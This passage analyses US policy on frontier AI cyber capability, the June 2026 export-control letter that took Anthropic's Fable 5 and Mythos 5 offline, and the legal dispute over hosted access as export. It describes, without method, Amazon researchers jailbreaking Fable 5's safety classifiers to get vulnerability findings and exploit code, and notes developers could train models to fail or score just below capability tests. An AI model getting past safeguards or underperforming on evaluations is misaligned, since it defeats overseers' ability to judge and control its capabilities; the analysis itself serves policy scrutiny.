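Measuring hacking ability is also harder than counting operations. The British results changed with a new version of the same model, so the answer a developer received about a model under development could be out of date after a few more weeks of training. The results also changed with the number of tokens the testers allowed. In the institute's shorter tests, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time when it could use 2.5 million tokens on each, and it solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the limit. A threshold therefore means little without a stated token limit and method of running the model. The agencies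 would also have to keep making the test harder, because they couldn't distinguish between models that solve nearly everything.

Entry 4E091 exempted some closed models that had fallen behind the best published one, but section 3 does not require a comparison with models that are already available. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that a leading open-weight model was only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. With a fixed threshold, the label could soon apply to models that anyone can download. The NSA might allow for this in its classified process, but outsiders cannot know whether it does.

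Developers face a similar difficulty with their own models. Under the compute rule, a company could work out its position from its own records. Under section 3, it can run its own hacking tests and compare the results with those for Mythos Preview, but it doesn't know the threshold, so it has to ask how close its model is. Ropes & Gray point out that the criteria also don't go through the public comment that usually accompanies a federal standard, and that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

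Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that only the second step is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label. Still, companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden). The government also can't easily test an unreleased model if its developer refuses access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists such refusals as one possible gap in the scheme.

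### The case for a secret threshold

The order does not explain why the process should be classified, but there are good reasons for at least some secrecy. A realistic hacking test may use flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic wrote in June that finding flaws had become faster than verifying and patching them, so publishing such a test could give attackers a list of targets. Publication would also let developers train a model on the tasks, or teach it to fail them, which would make the scores unreliable. A foreign government could also infer from the tasks which attacks the NSA most fears.

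The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that federal systems holding details of sensitive models and cyber threats could attract attackers. This is a reason to guard the results closely, but also a reason to collect less.

These arguments are stronger for the individual tasks than for the threshold. The British institute has published the number of steps in its simulated attack, the starting conditions and each model's success rate. The NSA could describe a threshold in similar terms, such as finishing an attack of a certain length in half of all attempts, and keep the tasks secret. Developers would then know roughly how close their models were to the threshold. Some might aim to score just below it, but the NSA could limit this by changing the tasks and testing with larger budgets.

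Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the May draft, counted the opaque benchmark among its drawbacks but thought the drawbacks worth accepting because of the serious cybersecurity threats that frontier models pose. They also argued that abandoning the order would leave in place a worse arrangement, in which officials get access through back channels on terms set case by case. The April objection to expanding access to Mythos Preview fits that description well. A secret threshold with a known procedure would be better, at least for developers that chose to take part and as long as officials followed the procedure.

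## 12 June 2026: the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, but Anthropic redirected certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

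The safety of the public release therefore depended on its safeguards. At launch, Anthropic wrote that without them people could misuse the model's skills in areas like cybersecurity "to cause serious damage". The company relied heavily on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and that the company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before.

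Before release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past them. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said that narrower jailbreaks exist for every model on the market and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

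It is unclear whether the government approved the release. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. Two days later, in *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

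### From Amazon's report to the White House

Within about two days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who had advised the US government on export controls. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tested the technique on publicly catalogued flaws and on code they had written with deliberate flaws (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). The report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software.

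Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the problem first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, gives the most detailed account of what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

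*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) gives a different account of how it began, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems with Fable 5 when Jassy spoke to them. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but did not name the companies.

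On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and that people could get the same results from other models. The officials were not persuaded and urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

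Anthropic and the White House give different accounts of how much time the company had. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" it did not specify. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Both accounts can be true, because the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ran out.

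They also disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic never refused to resolve the issue. Amodei may well have thought he was correcting a misunderstanding while officials heard a refusal.

### What the letter required

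Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered deemed exports and applied "until further notice". The letter set out how to apply, so it was formally a licence requirement rather than a ban, but Anthropic had little reason to expect a licence because of the presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule.

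The letter went much further than the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, because it made no exceptions for hosted access, close allies or permanent staff. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that some experts who favour export controls on advanced AI were puzzled that the order treated allies like adversaries.

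The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), it said in general terms that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic likewise said the letter contained no specific details of the concern. The accounts are consistent if Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires him to identify but gave no facts to support it.

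An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way. Other experts doubted that the power applies to a model whose weights stay on the provider's computers.

### Why a rule about nationality became a shutdown

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, and a provider may know only which company holds an account, not who uses it.

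Anthropic would have needed to know its users' immigration status as well as their nationality, because the EAR's definition of "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. It might have been able to run these checks within days or weeks for Mythos 5, which had a short list of partners, but it would have needed a new identity verification system for Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

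Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed online.

A US official's account suggests that the government wanted the models taken offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick called Amodei on 12 June at Trump's direction to say the letter was coming. Amodei read it, realised that the models would have to go offline and called back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the account is accurate, officials used a rule about foreign users to withdraw the models from Americans as well. They may have done so if they thought the models were too dangerous for general release, but the letter mentioned only the foreign risk.

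### Which test officials applied

The letter contained no technical threshold. The 2025 compute threshold was no longer in use, and the NSA had not yet written the classified test that Executive Order 14409 called for. In the days around the order, officials gave at least four reasons for restricting the models, mostly through the press. Each reason implies a different condition for lifting the control.

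| Reason | Who gave it | What would have satisfied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter | Confidence about who the users are |
| Someone had found a bypass | Sacks, on X | A fix |
| The model was at or above "Mythos level" | An official, to Axios | Government review before release |
| The government's own systems were not ready | An official, to Axios | Better defences, perhaps within weeks |

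Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first news report of the letter, included the last reason. Under that reason, Fable 5 would have stayed offline even if Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique that evening. Under the second reason, Fable 5 could have returned as soon as the technique was blocked, even if federal networks were still badly defended.

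The Mythos-level reason comes closest to a rule that other developers could apply. The official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Mythos 5 was newer and probably stronger, but without a stated test, OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-5.5 surpassed that level.

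Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios. It's unclear what they meant, since the order's framework was voluntary and the agencies had not designed it yet. Anthropic had in any case let the government test the safeguards before release.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic mainly argued that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new. It said that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also tried to reproduce the one exploit demonstration with eight models, and all of them succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model.

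If these results are right, the bypass let a user do very little that other available tools and models did not already allow. A Chinese intelligence officer could have got the results in Amazon's report from a Chinese model, and the export control did nothing to prevent that.

This view has some outside support. Moussouris thought that the government had misread the report and that defenders need this kind of help from AI models. On 14 June, over 80 security specialists and company leaders, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They believed other leading models had the same issue.

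But Anthropic ran the comparison and had an interest in the result. Its post gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so a model that succeeded once in fifty tries might count the same as one that always succeeded. Amazon's choice of targets is a bigger limitation. Catalogued and planted flaws may be fairly easy to find, and a task that every model completes cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The comparison is good evidence that what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests was unremarkable, but much weaker evidence about what it would have done if someone had used the same technique on harder targets.

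### The case for acting before proof

According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. The officials published no evidence for this at the time, but they did not need proof to act because the is-informed clause of the military-intelligence rule requires only "an unacceptable risk" of diversion.

There is a reasonable argument for setting the standard that low. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users, and one team had got past part of them within days. A hostile intelligence service could do the same without telling anyone. If it used the model to break into a hospital or a bank, nobody could undo the damage, whereas Anthropic could restore a suspended service in a few hours. That difference can justify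 suspending the service first and investigating afterwards.

The weakness in this argument is that the bypass should not have surprised anyone. Anthropic had said before the order that narrow jailbreaks were possible, and officials had let the release go ahead. If they expected someone to find one, its discovery was only weak evidence that the safeguards were worse than they had thought. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, but the same was true of the other leading models. Anthropic argued that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

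The suspension also cut off people who had been using Fable 5 for their work and defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Both groups lost access overnight, while attackers with other models kept working.

### Judging the behaviour or the capability

Much of the disagreement is about what officials should have judged. One option is to judge the behaviour in Amazon's report by whether a user could get the same results elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison suggests that they could, which would make the control unjustified by that test.

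The other option is to judge the capability behind the safeguards. On this view, it matters little that Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, because even with its safeguards completely bypassed it is a small model with modest hacking skills. Someone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have something like Mythos 5. Amazon's report then matters as evidence of how strong those safeguards are, and the important question is how much further the technique could have gone.

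Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. It called this a minor jailbreak, as opposed to a universal one or a narrow harmful one (which unlocks a single dangerous behaviour).

This is plausible, because a classifier that narrowly misjudges a borderline request may still recognise a dangerous one, which is much further from anything it would allow. But it needed testing, most obviously by trying the same technique on tasks that Mythos 5 could do and other models could not, and counting how often it worked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities that other models lacked. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but the article gives no results and does not specify whether the tests came before the letter.

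The bypass also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. Anthropic already let Mythos 5 users use the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might have unlocked. Officials could only have restricted Mythos 5 because of what it could do or who might be using it.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, answered questions about the decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

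Treasury and White House officials joined the calls with Amodei, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, looked at Amazon's findings. But there was no formal step at which other departments had to examine the evidence and could object. Kessler's explanation was also about licence applications, whereas section 4817 describes a separate interagency process for identifying emerging technologies.

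Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the report that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When asked whether BIS had done this evaluation, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for that work.

It is unclear who evaluated what before 12 June. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that CAISI had been under a stop-work order "for most of this situation", in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Ball gave no dates, so CAISI could have assessed the model before the stop-work order. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers later tested the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had reached that view before the letter, its assessment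 would hardly have been a reason to send it. The press accounts clearly describe only one check before the letter, in which the NSA looked at Amazon's findings. The agency had about a day to do so if the government first heard of the findings from Jassy's call.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Republican Keith Self also questioned whether BIS should spend more on enforcement before improving its policies. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to develop further rules for model releases. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. This makes the framework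 seem less voluntary, because a company that declines to take part now risks receiving a letter.

### Was the motive political?

Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the models on Pentagon work. According to Herrera and Nolan, no US business had received that label before. Anthropic challenged it in court. After the June order, Ball wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

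Some of what officials said supports the first reading. "They screwed us," one told Axios, adding that people who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance were now having doubts. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible, the solution could be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", which nobody can measure in a model.

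Sacks and a White House official denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Their denials are weak evidence, but the timing gives them some support. Wiles and Bessent had met Amodei in April, which Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) took as a possible easing of the conflict, and both attended the meeting on the morning of 12 June. Officials had also let the release of Fable 5 go ahead three days earlier, which would be odd if they were looking for a pretext.

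A dispute that began before Fable 5's public release offers better evidence of a security motive. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to have access to Mythos, but the company then disclosed that about 50 more had access. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic did not identify the additions for several days, and that officials began to consider export controls during that time. One of the organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

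Other news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic's side says it cut off the company's access promptly when the government asked. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Post reported that the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

A related claim has weaker support. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls with the company. The claim may be a vaguer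 version of the SK Telecom story.

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from anonymous people with reasons to defend their conduct. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Washington Post, whose report made Amazon's warning look less decisive. But Axios also reported the White House's concern about the telecommunications company, and Anthropic's side confirms that it withdrew a company's access.

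On balance, the evidence supports a security motive better than hostility towards Anthropic. Fear of diversion explains parts of the letter that the jailbreak does not, such as the inclusion of Mythos 5 and the reference to military intelligence. It also partly explains the worldwide scope, because the suspected leak ran through a company in an allied country. Hostility could still have affected how quickly officials imposed the control and how much they believed Amodei on the phone. The source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause access. By that account, another developer with the same model and flaw could have avoided the order by responding differently on Friday afternoon.

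## Whether using a hosted model is an export: the legal dispute, June to November 2026

Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 never received the models' weights and only used the models over the internet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to stop foreigners from doing this, although export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access. The Commerce Department did not respond to questions about its authority, so lawyers have had to reconstruct its argument from the letter. The argument needs these claims:

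1. A model is an item subject to the EAR.
2. Letting a foreign person use the model counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. Section 744.22(b), the is-informed clause of the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS require a licence for such use in every country.
4. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the department require the same licence as an interim control on an emerging technology.

The two legal powers are alternatives, so the government could lose on one and still win. But both apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, and if using a hosted model is none of these, neither power covers it.

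### Whether a model is an item

The EAR defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, and it covers nearly every item in the United States. A model consists of files of weights and program code, so the government can easily argue that the EAR covers the files themselves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

It is harder to say what kind of item a model is. Section 4817 concerns technology, and the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. For example, the drawings for a pump are technology because a factory needs them to make the pump. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out on Mondaq that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

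The government could answer that the weights are information necessary to use the model, since its program code does nothing without them. BIS had classified weights as technology in 2025, under entry 4E091. If a court instead treated weights like object code, the department could still require a licence to send them to Canada, but not to show them to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the possibility that the exclusion for published software (section 734.7) covered the models. This argument looks weak because the exclusion concerns software that people can download and pass on. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public, but nobody could download the model or share it.

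### Whether access is an export

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter used the EAR's ordinary definitions, which covered sending or taking the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Read literally, these definitions don't cover a customer in Toronto who types a question into a website. Anthropic could have argued that the letter covered only copies of the weights and the foreign employees who worked with them.

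It had good reasons not to try, since the letter threatened criminal penalties and Lutnick had reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive that he wanted the models offline. The department's later conduct also fits the broad reading. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain Mythos 5 customers' foreign employees, who would not have needed an exemption if using a hosted model required no licence.

BIS's guidance is the main evidence against the broad reading. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 dealt with cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's computers or software over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the central sentence: "The service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the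 user. The Mayer Brown lawyers read the three opinions together to mean that remote use of software is neither an export nor a deemed export unless the user also receives technology or source code. They add that companies have widely relied on the opinions and that BIS still had them on its website.

BIS took a similar view of the word "release" in a 2016 rule. It explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because the foreign person must learn something about the technology itself. Harvard Law Review notes that a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

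The government could reply that BIS wrote the opinions about ordinary computing, and that an AI model's answers can give away part of the model. Other developers can train their own models on those answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models. On this argument, if enough answers can transfer the model's abilities, giving access to the model is a slow way of releasing it.

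Harvard Law Review responds by comparing model access to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why access to a model should count as a release just because a user might distill it.

The comparison is imperfect because distillation can be cheap, as DeepSeek's small models showed. But a developer that distils a model gets a new model with some of the same skills, not the original weights. A lawyer in Toronto who asks for help with a contract also contributes nothing to distillation. Distillation is therefore a better argument for stopping suspicious bulk use than for cutting off every foreign customer.

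### Answers as exports

A different theory avoids the problem of release by treating the model's answers as the controlled item. Rozenshtein points out that the definition of technology could include an answer containing information necessary to develop or use something the EAR already covers, such as software for attacking computer networks. The provider sends that answer to the user, so if the user is in Moscow, information has left the country just as if an American consultant had emailed it.

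This is probably the government's best argument that something was exported, but it is limited because most answers contain no such information. If a French bank uses Fable 5 to summarise its correspondence and a hacker in Paris uses it to write attack code, only the answer given to the hacker is plausibly an export of controlled technology. To justify blocking both, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably distinguish between them. The legal question therefore depends on the factual dispute over Amazon's jailbreak.

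The letter also doesn't fit the theory well, because it required a licence for the two models by name without mentioning particular kinds of answers or the controlled items those answers might help produce. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has requested yet are at most "potential access", which BIS had said was not a release.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026 because, according to Rozenshtein, export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. It had not become law by mid-November.

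Critics of the letter infer that BIS lacks the power the bill would give it. The House vote alone is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt and one chamber cannot change the law. According to WilmerHale, BIS itself lobbied for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute. That is stronger evidence, though the government could still say it wanted express authority to avoid lawsuits over a power it already had.

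BIS can also change its interpretation of a regulation, and an advisory opinion does not bind it as a statute does. But a company that followed the published opinions would have a strong objection to criminal penalties, because it had no fair warning that hosted use needed a licence. The June letter gave Anthropic that warning, while every other provider still had only the opinions.

### A rule about named countries, used worldwide

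Even if access is an export, the scope of Lutnick's letter is open to question. The is-informed clause in section 744.22(b) is about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that public evidence of the models' hacking skills gave BIS a factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use, but they found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on that basis.

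The government's best reply is that diversion usually goes through third countries. A Chinese intelligence unit could use a front company in Singapore or a stolen password in Spain, and the provider would see only an ordinary customer. Officials already suspected that a South Korean company with access to Mythos had ties to China. The clause does not limit BIS to shipments addressed to the named countries, and ECRA separately requires the Commerce Secretary to maintain a process for informing companies individually that they need a licence.

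This is a fair argument for covering customers in allied countries whom Anthropic couldn't identify, but it is much weaker for people the company knew well, such as the British and Canadian researchers on its staff. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign employees might bar some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The clause also refers to specific exports, reexports and transfers. The letter named two models but did not specify recipients. BIS's 2025 letter on Nvidia's H20 chip was equally broad about the product, but it applied only to exports to China. If a court accepted the letter's worldwide scope, little would distinguish a military-intelligence control from a general power to restrict any powerful product, because a foreign intelligence service might want almost all of them.

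### The interim-control power

Section 4817 would fill this gap, because it is not limited to military intelligence or a list of countries. But it seems to require an identification process, with public comment, before any interim control, and there is no public record that officials put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through one. Anthropic had released both models only three days before the letter.

The government could argue that it had already consulted the public in November 2018, when BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. It could also argue that Congress would not have provided for interim controls if officials had to wait months before using them. The second argument is somewhat persuasive. The first is weaker, because the 2018 notice asked how to identify such technologies within very broad fields. If that were sufficient consultation,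 BIS could have imposed an interim control on almost any AI product since then without consulting again.

A court might also ask whether Congress would have given officials so much power without saying so plainly. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded before the dispute that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation for this reason. The government would answer that restricting two products from one company does not create a licensing system. That answer becomes less convincing if the government sends similar letters to other developers.

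A possible alternative was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers a wider range of transactions than the EAR. The Treasury's sanctions office already uses it to prohibit some cloud services to Russia. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the sanctions office has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review considers this route even less legally secure than the one Lutnick took.

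### Questions from Congress

House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In the letter, published by Liccardo's office, they asked 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. They wanted to know which legal powers the department had used, whether it had followed the notice and interagency requirements, and what facts supported the finding about military intelligence.

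Other questions would have mattered even if the order was plainly lawful:

- Who had tested the models, and with what results?
- Did other models, including open-weight ones, have the same capability, and had the department tested them all against the same standard?
- What criteria would the department use to lift the requirement or grant a licence, and who would decide?
- Would other developers receive similar letters?

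Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of an interagency review at his July hearing. According to S&P Global (2026), Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, and Kessler referred to the "tools" at BIS's disposal.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The legal theory came before a court only briefly. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Anthropic's models. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned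 to request a preliminary order against its enforcement.

Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on IEEPA's protection for informational materials. Lutnick had invoked ECRA, which has no such protection, so Legion would first have had to persuade the judge that the protection applied to Lutnick's order.

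Anthropic was not a party to Legion's lawsuit. It was negotiating for the return of its models and told reporters it was grateful for the administration's partnership. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). No judge ruled on whether hosted access is an export.

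The department did not concede that point when it lifted the restrictions. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for the export or deemed export of the models, and gave BIS's new evaluation of the diversion risks as the reason. The department could therefore use the same theory again.

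### How much a court could review

Legion would have faced a serious obstacle even if the controls had stayed in place. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from that act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, so a company ordinarily can't win by showing that BIS had weak evidence or abandoned its advisory opinions without explanation.

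A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave them. For the second argument, courts generally require a clear violation of the statute, not just a doubtful reading of it. The argument fits the dispute over whether access is an export better than it fits most disputes, because this one concerns the meaning of words rather than the quality of secret intelligence. But a judge might find the department's reading strained and still not consider it a clear violation.

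In Anthropic's other dispute with the government, a federal judge in Northern California ruled in August against the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon had acted under different law, so the ruling does not settle any question about export controls. But it shows that a judge will sometimes examine whether a national security claim is justified.

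Anthropic might have made a similar retaliation claim against the June letter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the export control and linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. But he did not sign the letter, and the evidence that Commerce and White House officials feared diversion would have made retaliation harder to prove.

### The encryption cases and free speech

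The constitutional argument draws on lawsuits from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In 1996, a federal district court ruled that source code is speech.

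A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no firm deadline for a final decision and no meaningful review in court. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide it again. Courts may therefore find *Bernstein* persuasive but are not bound by it.

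Other courts disagreed about how much protection code should get. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge in Washington upheld the licence requirement for a disk of encryption source code, although anyone could export the same code in a printed book. He reasoned that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it.

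These cases help Anthropic less than they appear to, because people can read source code and learn from it but can't do this with a file of weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect more protection for text that people produce with a model, and users who lose access can no longer produce that text. The government could answer, as in *Karn*, that it restricted a tool because of its function, without singling out any message.

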